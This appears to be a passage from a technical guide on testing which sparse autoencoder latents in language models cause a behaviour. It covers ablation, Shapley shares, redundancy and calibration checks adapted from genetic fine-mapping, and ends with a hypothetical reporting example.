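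Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found evidence that this happens in real models. In many language models, a few activation entries take extremely large values, so most of the variance in the activations lies along one direction. Several latents often reconstruct this direction together, and their components in other directions can cancel. In four of the models, Delisle and Tan took the 50 latents whose ablation did the most damage and removed only the part of each latent's contribution outside the dominant direction. This reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage from full ablation. Most of these latents had no match in another training run.

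The Gemma-2 models were much less affected. In other models, a researcher should check whether the decoder directions of a set's members partly align with the dominant direction, and should draw random sets with similar alignment.

### When either latent is enough

The third row of the table is the easiest to miss. Suppose two latents have activations a = b = 1 and the output is

min(1, a + b)

Suppose two latents each add 1 to a sum, and the output equals that sum but can't exceed 1. Removing either latent leaves a sum of 1, so the output doesn't change. Removing both lowers the output by 1. A researcher who ablated each latent alone would conclude that neither matters.

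A gradient doesn't help here because the output is flat around a sum of 2. The intervention attribution that Guo and colleagues use would therefore be zero for each latent and for the two together.

Philosophers call it overdetermination when two causes operate at once and each would have been sufficient. In preemption, one cause operates and keeps a backup from acting. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) explains that a test that removes one cause at a time fails in both cases. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that some attention heads act as such backups and recommends searching over sets of components. Mueller also suggests activating a component where it is normally inactive to see whether it can produce the behavior.

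*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang et al., 2025) shows why removing components and restoring them give different answers. It distinguishes OR gates, where any input is enough, AND gates, where every input is necessary, and ADDER gates, where the inputs add up. Removing one component at a time from a working model reveals the inputs to AND and ADDER gates but misses those to OR gates. Restoring one component at a time to a model in which all are corrupted reveals the inputs to OR and ADDER gates but misses those to AND gates. Steps 2 and 4 of the procedure combine the two approaches.

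They used this difference to sort the connections between components in GPT-2 into AND, OR and ADDER gates, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. They removed one or two connections from each gate. Removing one connection from an OR gate had little effect. Removing two from an AND gate did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two from an ADDER gate did much more damage than removing one. The connections into an OR gate almost always came from components with the same function. Latents that share a feature might behave like these components, though they didn't test latents.

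It is unclear how often latents are redundant in this sense. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model, and that the effects of several causes usually add up. Experiments by Ma and colleagues mostly support this. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one layer and token, removed random subsets, and measured the share of the variation in the output that the sum of individual effects left unexplained. This share is one third for min(1, a + b), but the median for subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B was only 0.02.

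Across 18 combinations of model and behavior, summing the latents' individual effects ranked new subsets almost correctly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978. Including a term for each pair of latents raised the correlation to 0.996. But these latents were chosen because they were active, so most of them probably had different functions. The latents in a credible set of near-duplicates could be more redundant.

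Steering effects were much less additive. Ma and colleagues tested combinations of 16 published steering directions in Llama-3.1 8B on 1,400 exam questions. Individual effects alone left 64% of the variation unexplained, and adding pairwise terms reduced this to 39%. A researcher who steers with a whole set should therefore test the combination directly.

### Splitting the effect between latents

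A common way to divide a joint effect is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. In the form given by *Additive Models Explained* (2025), the share of latent j in a set of n latents is

φ_j = sum over all subsets K without j of [ |K|! (n − |K| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(K and j) − v(K) ]

This is equivalent to restoring the latents one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change when j is restored. With min(1, a + b), restoring a first raises the output by 1, and restoring it second adds nothing, so its share is 0.5. The share of b is also 0.5. But very different models give the same split:

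| Output | Neither | Only a | Only b | Both | Shapley shares | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | −1 |
| (a + b) / 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |
| a × b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |

The last column is the pairwise interaction:

v(both) − v(only a) − v(only b) + v(neither)

*InstaSHAP* (2025) explains that the Shapley value divides each interaction equally among its members. In the first model, each latent is worth 1 by itself and receives half of the interaction of −1, so its Shapley value is 1/2. In the third, each is worth 0 by itself and receives half of the interaction of 1, which also gives 1/2.

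The split is informative when interactions are small. If the shares are 0.9 and 0.1 and the interaction is near zero, one latent contributes nine times as much as the other. The shares always add up to the total effect, and a latent that never changes the output gets a share of zero.

When the interaction is large, the shares don't show how many latents someone would have to ablate to remove the behavior. They would have to ablate both in the first model, but either one would be enough in the third. A researcher should therefore report the interaction, or all four outputs, alongside the shares.

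*MinShap* (2026), a Shapley-based framework for measuring redundancy, assumes that a latent that adds nothing to a small set also adds nothing to a larger one. The paper describes this as natural for SAE latents because their effects should be roughly additive. The assumption holds when the output is min(1, a + b) but fails when it is a × b, because a adds nothing until b is present. The paper's formula for latents also omits the reconstruction error, so the output may differ from the original model's even before any latent is removed.

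Shapley shares of 0.5 for two latents divide a known joint effect equally between them. These shares are easy to confuse with PIPs of 0.5, which can mean that one latent has the whole effect but the data can't show which.

The shares also depend on how v is defined. *Additive Models Explained* defines it as the expected output given the values of the variables in the subset, and assumes that the variables are independent, which correlated latents are not. In the earlier toy model with identical latents A and B, either one predicts the output equally well, so a split based on recorded activations would give them equal shares. Ablation would show that B does nothing, so v has to be computed from ablations if the shares are meant to support a claim about interventions.

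### Latents that interventions can't separate

Ablation distinguished A from B because the model's behavior depended on only one of them. This is possible only if their decoder directions differ and the rest of the model responds to the difference.

For a small edit, the change in the output is the length of the edit times the output's slope in that direction. If two unit vectors have a cosine similarity of c, their difference has length √(2 − 2c), which falls from 1.41 at c = 0 to 0.14 at c = 0.99. So at c = 0.99, the effects of equal small steps along the two vectors can differ by at most 14% of the effect of a step of the same size in the most sensitive direction.

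Ablating two latents that share a direction might give different results, because one may be more active. If their activations are 3 and 1, ablating the first should have about three times the effect of ablating the second. This difference shows how much of the shared direction each latent supplies, but it doesn't show that they have different functions. The researcher should report such latents as a group.

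Two latents with different directions can have the same effect on one output. Latents 6510 and 1085, for example, both help the model spell words that start with S. Measuring a second output, such as whether the model can give a synonym for "short", might distinguish them.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a pair of latents that steering can't separate. In a dictionary for Pythia-160M, latent 41902 fires on "the" and latent 46571 fires on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times in the sample, but only 7 times together. Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74.

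Zhang and Wang added equal amounts of each direction to the activation on 18 prompts, at positions where neither latent was active. Both edits made the word "aim" more likely, raising its logit by averages of 0.56 and 0.61. The two sets of effects had a cosine similarity of 0.94.

The latents differ mainly in when they fire. On a prompt that activates only 41902, ablating 46571 has no effect, so ablation on ordinary text still shows which latent acts in which context. A researcher could describe the pair as one output direction that the SAE has divided between two contexts. Such pairs may be fairly common. Zhang and Wang found that about 22% of pairs with similar decoder directions fired at largely separate positions.

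### Measuring the output instead of later latents

After an ablation, a researcher might look at which latents in the next layer change instead of measuring the model's output. The results can be misleading with TopK SAEs, which keep only the k highest-scoring latents.

Suppose an SAE keeps only the two latents with the highest scores, and three latents score 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. An ablation in the previous layer lowers the second score to 2.8. The second latent's activation then drops from 3.0 to zero, and the third's rises from zero to 2.9, although no score moved by more than 0.2.

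Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested the effect of removing one latent in five public pairs of TopK SAEs, each covering two consecutive layers of one of three small Pythia models. The removal changed which latents the next layer's SAE selected in 74% to 89% of cases. When the selection changed, the latents that entered or left accounted for an average of 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations. In an SAE that keeps every positive score, latents that switched on or off accounted for only 5%.

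An attribution graph predicts such changes from gradients, normally with the set of selected latents held fixed. In the example, it would predict a drop of 0.2 in the second latent and no change in the third. Li's alternative adds each latent's predicted change to its score, then selects the top k again. On one pair of SAEs for Pythia-70M, this cut the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is a perfect prediction and 1 is the error from predicting no change.

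However, the new selection predicted the model's output less accurately than the old one, even though it predicted latent activations better. Li put the predicted activations back into the model and tested how well they reproduced the effect of each ablation on subject-verb agreement. The average error was 0.285 with the new selection and 0.146 with the old one. Predicting no change would have given an error of 0.237.

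This happens because swapping one latent for another exaggerates the change in the activation. Across the five pairs, the latents that entered or left typically implied a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the real one. In the model, the SAE's reconstruction error also changes and cancels the excess, but Li's test held that error at its old value, so the excess remained.

A latent switching off in the next layer is therefore weak evidence that the ablation affected the behavior. The researcher should run the rest of the model on the edited activation and measure the output. Rerunning the model can also be faster than predicting the changes. For 48 interventions on a data-center GPU, recomputing the next layer exactly took 2.9 milliseconds, while Li's method took 10.3. Li's predictions also became less accurate as more latents were removed together, which makes them a poor substitute for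 step 3.

### Sets that work on some prompts but not others

A set that passes the check on one group of prompts may fail on another. Li and Subramani tested this on six tasks in Gemma-2-2B by ablating the latents that reached the top tenth on at least half of a task's prompts. On average, this shared set covered only 17% of a prompt's top latents. The figure was 9% for individual neurons and at least 91% on every task for larger components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks). Dictionaries four times as large didn't improve the overlap on the three tasks they rechecked.

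They compared each shared set with a random set of the same number of latents, using a measure they call necessity:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the shared set) / original accuracy

It was between 0.57 and 0.75 for addition, a question-answering task about colors, and two sets of science questions, so the shared latents mattered for those tasks. It was near zero for Boolean logic and for completing a sentence with the right name. The Boolean result is uninformative because the model's accuracy was already close to chance.

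For names, removing each prompt's own top latents did make the right name far less likely, so a researcher who tested only the shared set could wrongly conclude that no group of latents mattered. A regression across the same prompts might also show little effect, since latents for the template would hardly vary and each latent for a name might be active on only a few prompts.

Li and Subramani also ablated the sets found for other tasks, a comparison that the five-step procedure lacks. With its own set removed, addition lost all of its accuracy, and the color and science tasks lost 55% to 72% of theirs. These four tasks still lost 26% to 31% when another task's set was removed. Averaged over all six tasks, removing a task's own set reduced its accuracy by 28 percentage points more, as a share of the original, than removing the other sets did. The latents were therefore fairly specific to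 their tasks, but a good part of the damage came from removing latents that are important to the model in general. Ablating a credible set for one behavior should likewise reduce that behavior more than ablating sets found for unrelated behaviors.

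## Testing calibration and writing up the result

Ablation can show whether the latents in a credible set affect the output, but not whether the set's stated 95% coverage is accurate. SuSiE's coverage fell to 90% with five effects even in simulations that matched its assumptions, and latents fit those assumptions less well.

We can't test calibration on real outcomes, because nobody knows which latent is the right answer. *Longitudinal plasmode algorithms to evaluate statistical methods in realistic scenarios* notes that, with real data in general, researchers can't measure the coverage of their intervals without a known truth. Fully artificial data have a known truth, but they rarely reproduce the correlations in a real dictionary. Statisticians often compromise with plasmode simulation. *Simulation study to evaluate when Plasmode simulation is superior to parametric simulation* (Stolte,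 Schreck and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resampling real variables and generating the outcome from a model that the researcher chooses. For latents, this means using real activations and simulating the behavior.

### Planting an effect on a known latent

The test has five steps:

1. Record every latent's activation on the prompts in the study.
2. Pick a latent j at random and generate an outcome y = βz_j + noise.
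3. Run the whole procedure on y, including the initial screening, SuSiE and the purity filter.
4. Note whether each reported set contains latent j.
5. Repeat with new latents and new noise.

Suppose 230 runs yield 200 credible sets, with one set in each of 200 runs and none in the other 30. If 172 of the sets contain the planted latent, coverage is 172/200 = 86%. The standard error is

√(0.86 × 0.14 / 200) = 0.025

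or about 2.5 percentage points, so the true coverage is probably between 81% and 90%. A procedure with 95% coverage would do this badly only about once in a million tries. The 95% label is therefore wrong. The 30 runs without a set don't count against coverage, but they reduce power to 172/230, or 75%.

Twenty sets would have been too few, because a procedure with 95% coverage gets 17 or fewer out of 20 about 8% of the time, and 17 out of 20 is also about 85%.

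Examining the 28 failures can reveal their cause. Suppose the screen kept only the 512 most active latents, and in 19 of the failures it had already dropped the planted one. SuSiE could then only report a substitute. Of the other 181 sets, 172 (95%) contain the planted latent, so SuSiE worked as intended and the screen caused the problem. A researcher who planted effects only on latents that had passed the screen would have measured 95% and missed the screening problem.

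The remedy in that case is to widen the screen. If most failures had come from SuSiE itself, the researcher could raise the nominal level until the measured coverage reached 95%, then confirm the coverage on new runs, since the old ones were used to choose the level.

The invented outcome should be about as hard to analyze as the real one. The researcher can choose β so that the largest z-scores resemble those in the real study. Independent normal noise makes the test too easy if the real prompts share templates. Shuffling the fitted model's residuals from the real outcome between templates in whole blocks is better, because it keeps the noise correlated among prompts that share a template.

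Small effects elsewhere in the dictionary can also affect calibration. In *Improving fine-mapping by modeling infinitesimal effects*, Cui, Elzur and colleagues (2024) simulated traits for about 150,000 people. When many small effects made up three-quarters of the genetic contribution, only about 80% of variants with a PIP of at least 0.9 were causal, although their PIPs implied about 97%. Imputation errors and causal variants missing from the list did not cause such miscalibration in these simulations. Cui and colleagues' modified method, SuSiE-inf, allows every variant to have a small effect and was better calibrated.

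A behavior could easily depend a little on hundreds of latents. To test calibration in this case, a researcher can give a few hundred other latents small effects on the invented outcome and count a set as correct only if it contains the main latent.

The same runs can test whether the PIPs are calibrated. If they are, about a quarter of all latents with a PIP between 0.2 and 0.3 should be planted. Kartau and Pirinen plot this comparison for variants and put a confidence interval around each share, which is important because some PIP ranges contain few variables.

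A failed test is more informative than a passed one because the invented outcome is linear by construction and the text affects it only through the chosen latents. Confounding and interactions in the real model could still make a set wrong, so the measured coverage is closer to a best case than to a guarantee.

### Planting an effect that no latent matches

The first test always has one latent as its right answer, but a feature that the dictionary has split or absorbed doesn't. A second test therefore plants the effect on a direction u in the model's activation space:

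y = β(u · h) + noise

Here h is the model's original activation, not the SAE's reconstruction of it.

The researcher can take u from another SAE training run on the same model, choosing a latent whose decoder direction has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the dictionary under test. The tested dictionary then represents u in pieces or not at all, even though an SAE did find it in the model. A random direction would be a worse choice, because the model may represent nothing along it. To imitate absorption more closely, the researcher can choose a family of latents, such as one general latent and ten specific ones, and make the outcome rise by 1 whenever any of them fires.

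No single latent is correct for these directions, so coverage doesn't apply. The most useful measure is probably how often the procedure still returns one latent with high confidence. Suppose it returns a one-latent set with a PIP above 0.9 for 34 of 100 such directions, and a correct one-latent set for 80 of 100 ordinary planted latents. If half of the features that researchers study have a matching latent and half don't, about 34/(34 + 80), or 30%, of the confident one-latent results would identify only a piece of the feature or a proxy for it.

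The researcher can then add the safeguard from the fine-mapping comparison (a candidate column for the shared direction) and count how many of the 34 errors it catches. The column has to come from a probe, because using u itself would build the answer into the test.

SAE researchers usually run planted checks at an earlier stage, by training SAEs on artificial activations. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses such a check because the true concepts in real activations are unknown. It found that one dictionary shared by several models recovered the planted concepts just as well as separate dictionaries matched after training did. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), stronger correlations between features let SAEs explain more of the variance but made their latents slightly worse classifiers. These experiments test how well SAE training recovers features, whereas planting an outcome on real activations tests the attribution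 procedure for a dictionary the researcher already has.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) calibrates its tests on a toy model with known answers before applying them to published SAEs, where a probe direction has to substitute for the ground truth. The paper calls this substitute the "weakest link" and recommends reporting results at several similarity thresholds and layers. The 0.7 cutoff above should also be varied, since a different cutoff would change which directions count as unmatched.

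### What geneticists learned about coverage

Geneticists have found that the label on a credible set can be wrong even when the statistical model is nearly right. Hutchinson, Watson and Wallace (2020), in *Improving the coverage of credible sets in Bayesian genetic fine-mapping*, simulated regions with one causal variant each. They compared the claimed coverage of each set, which is the sum of its members' PIPs, with the share of 5,000 replicate sets that contained the causal variant. The error depended on the strength of the signal:

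| Smallest p-value in the region | Approximate z-score | Claimed coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10⁻⁴ | Below 3.9 | Too high |
| 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴ | 3.9 to 7.1 | Too low |
| Below 10⁻¹² | Above 7.1 | About right |

Hutchinson and colleagues attribute the bias to selection. The model's prior includes many small effects, but geneticists usually fine-map only regions with a strong signal, where the effects tend to be larger and easier to locate. Most published sets therefore have a higher true coverage than their stated coverage. In one simulated region with 200 variants, a 90% set had eight members and a true coverage of 97%. Lowering the threshold to 78% cut the set to four members and brought the true coverage to 91%.

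Their correction needs only the z-scores and the correlations, so a researcher could apply it to latents:

1. Estimate the strength of the effect as the average absolute z-score, weighted by PIP. For latents P, Q, R and T in the earlier example, this is about 5.9.
2. Treat one plausible candidate as the true effect, and simulate 1,000 sets of z-scores that have the observed correlations.
3. Build a credible set from each simulation and count how many contain that candidate.
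4. Repeat for the other candidates and average the results, again weighting by PIP.

This took about a minute for 1,000 variants. But it assumes a single effect and leaves out the initial screening, so it is a quick check and does not replace the planted-effect test.

In 39 regions associated with type 1 diabetes, the correction shrank the 95% set in 27 and reduced the total number of candidates from 658 to 582. One set shrank from two variants, with PIPs of 0.86 and 0.14, to the first variant alone. Its estimated coverage was still 95%, because coverage describes how often the procedure succeeds over repeated data sets, and in some of those it would return both variants. In the observed data, the second variant still had a 14% probability under the model. For latents, it seems better to report the measured coverage and keep both candidates in the set.

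Planted tests should also use the same selection rule as the real study. If a researcher analyzes only behaviors for which some latent has a z-score above 5, they should count only planted runs that pass the same threshold. Rarely firing latents need particular care because they often produce weak signals, and the labels in the simulations were overconfident when signals were weak.

### When a finding does not replicate

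Another check is to repeat the analysis on new prompts, but a latent that fails to pass the threshold again may still be causal. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Genome-wide fine-mapping improves identification of causal variants*, simulated traits using real genotypes. Of the variants with a PIP above 0.9 in a sample of 100,000 people, only about 33% passed the same threshold in a new sample of equal size, compared with 71% in a sample twice as large. Yet in a simulation of the same size, 97.8% of the variants above the threshold were causal.

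Most of the findings that failed to replicate were therefore true. A z-score varies from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of about 1. With 16,000 latents and the prior from the earlier example, a latent without near-duplicates needs a z-score of about 5.4 to reach a PIP of 0.9. A latent with a real effect and an expected z-score of 5 reaches that threshold in only about 35% of samples, so a researcher who finds it in one sample will often miss it in a second sample of the same size. Doubling the sample size raises the expected z-score to 7.1 and the chance of finding the latent to about 95%. The gain in the genetic simulation was smaller, presumably because many of the effects were weaker.

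Wu and colleagues also used a less strict threshold and found that 79.6% of the variants had a PIP above 0.1 in the new sample of equal size. When the first sample had 200,000 people and the second had 100,000, only 19% passed 0.9 again, because the first sample was large enough to detect effects that could not be confirmed in the second.

Failure to replicate is a warning when the PIP collapses in a much larger sample. Cui and colleagues fine-mapped ten traits in about 366,000 people and in a subsample of 100,000. Of the variants with a PIP above 0.9 in the subsample, 15% fell below 0.1 in the full sample with SuSiE, and 12% with FINEMAP. If the PIPs had been calibrated, only about 2% of these variants would have been false. In simulations where the model was correct, the failure rate closely matched the rate implied by the PIPs. The variants that failed were also less likely to lie in parts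 of the genome with a known function, which is further evidence that many of them were false.

This second design suits latents well because it is easy to get more prompts. A researcher can repeat the analysis with several times as many prompts and check both the total probability of the credible set and each PIP. If the probability moves from latent P to its near-duplicate Q, the set has still replicated even though P has not. But successful replication doesn't rule out confounding, because a topic that drives both a latent and the output will do so in any number of similar prompts.

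### A reporting form

Genetics papers routinely list the settings used to compute a credible set. For example, *GWAS Fine-Mapping for Soybean First Pod Insertion Height Identifies Candidate Genomic Regions* gives the software version, the width of each region, the sample size, the priors and the convergence rule, and treats sets with a purity below 0.5 as unreliable. A report on latents needs to list similar settings, plus the dictionary, the intervention and the measured coverage.

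The form below describes a hypothetical case, and every entry is invented. A chat model writing in French has to choose between "vous", the formal word for "you", and "tu", the informal one. The researcher wants to know which latents affect the choice.

| Item | Hypothetical entry |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Average change in the log-odds of "vous" over "tu" after setting the latents to zero at the last token, with the reconstruction error kept |
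| Dictionary | Layer 12; TopK; 16,384 latents, 64 active per token; seed 0 |
| Prompts | 1,200 independently written messages on eight topics; 800 for selection and 400 for interventions; one token from each; regression adjusts for topic |
| Screening rule | All latents that fire on at least 20 selection prompts (1,940 latents); no use of the outcome |
| Grouping rule | SuSiE with at most 10 effects, an estimated prior variance, a 95% level and a minimum purity of 0.5; separate search for latents that supply a probe's "formal address" direction |
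| Credible sets | One set: latent 3307 (PIP 0.58) and latent 11892 (PIP 0.38); purity 0.96 |
| Joint effect | Ablating both lowers the log-odds by 1.5 (95% interval 1.3 to 1.7); largest drop from 99 matched random pairs is 0.2 |
| Single effects | Ablating 3307 lowers the log-odds by 0.4 and ablating 11892 by 0.3; interaction −0.8 |
| Other seeds | In three of four, one latent matches both members; in the fourth, two latents do; ablating the matches costs 1.3 to 1.6 |
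| Other widths | With 65,536 latents, three near-duplicates match; ablating all three costs 1.5 |
| Measured coverage | 191 of 200 sets contain the planted latent (95.5%, standard error 1.5 points); 34 of 100 unmatched directions yield a one-latent set with a PIP above 0.9 |

The researcher should fill in the first five rows before seeing any results. Li followed a similar rule in the study of attribution graphs. Li fixed the SAEs, token positions and success criteria before evaluating any prediction, and marked each analysis added later.

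The row on seeds may be the hardest to fill in. Li had to train new SAEs because no public release included a second training seed for the dictionaries in the study. A researcher who can't do this should write "not tested" instead of leaving out the row.

Matching latents across runs is simpler. Gerasimov and colleagues found that a stricter, one-to-one rule gave almost the same matches as their cosine-similarity rule. With TopK dictionaries, the researcher should also check encoder scores, because a latent that looks absent in another run may have narrowly missed selection. When Li transferred attribution graphs between seeds, much of what seemed to disappear lay on latents just below the activation cutoff.

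The form also helps readers judge which claims the evidence supports. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, grades evidence for claims about a latent's role in the model's mechanism. It rates behavioral changes without adequate controls as weak evidence and a targeted intervention with the predicted effect as moderate. Stronger evidence includes tests of other pathways that could explain the result. The survey describes a 2024 experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which an edit changed the model's answer through a pathway that was inactive before the edit. The hypothetical case has good controls but no test of other pathways, so it better supports a claim about the effect of ablation than one about how the model normally chooses the pronoun.

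### Wording for three results

**One latent.** Suppose the credible set had contained only latent 3307, ablating it had produced almost the whole effect, and the search with the probe had found no other latent with a substantial share of the direction. The researcher could write:

> In this dictionary, latent 3307 affects the choice of "vous" over "tu". It is the only member of its 95% credible set (PIP 0.98). Ablating it lowers the log-odds of "vous" by 1.4 on new prompts (95% interval 1.2 to 1.6). The dictionaries trained with the four other seeds each contain a matching latent. In planted tests, 95.5% of credible sets contained the right latent, but the procedure also returned a single latent for 34 of 100 directions that no latent matched.

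The last sentence belongs in the main text because a reader who sees only one name is most likely to assume that the latent and the feature are the same thing.

**A set whose members cannot be told apart.** This is the result in the form:

> Latents 3307 and 11892 together affect the choice of "vous" over "tu". Ablating both lowers the log-odds of "vous" by 1.5, while ablating either one alone lowers them by 0.3 to 0.4. The two latents fire on nearly the same prompts (purity 0.96), and we cannot assign the effect to one of them. Most other training runs have a single latent in their place.

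Ablation shows that each of these two latents contributes and can largely replace the other, so it would be wrong to write "One of these two latents is responsible." A researcher who had run only the regression would need to make a weaker claim: "The log-odds of 'vous' depend on at least one of latents 3307 and 11892, given the other latents on the list (95% credible set, PIPs 0.58 and 0.38)."

**A feature spread over several latents.** Suppose instead that latent 3307 fired on most formal messages, but four narrower latents replaced it on messages with titles such as "Madame" or "Docteur". SuSiE might report 3307 alone, or list some of the others as separate effects. The researcher should describe the direction first and the latents second:

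> The choice of "vous" over "tu" depends on a "formal address" direction that this dictionary divides among at least five latents. Latent 3307 supplies it on 78% of formal messages, and four narrower latents supply it on most of the rest. Ablating all five lowers the log-odds of "vous" by 1.6, compared with 1.2 for 3307 alone. We identified the group with a probe trained on separate prompts, so we may have missed latents that fire rarely. Dictionaries trained with other seeds divide the direction differently, but their matching latents span a similar subspace.
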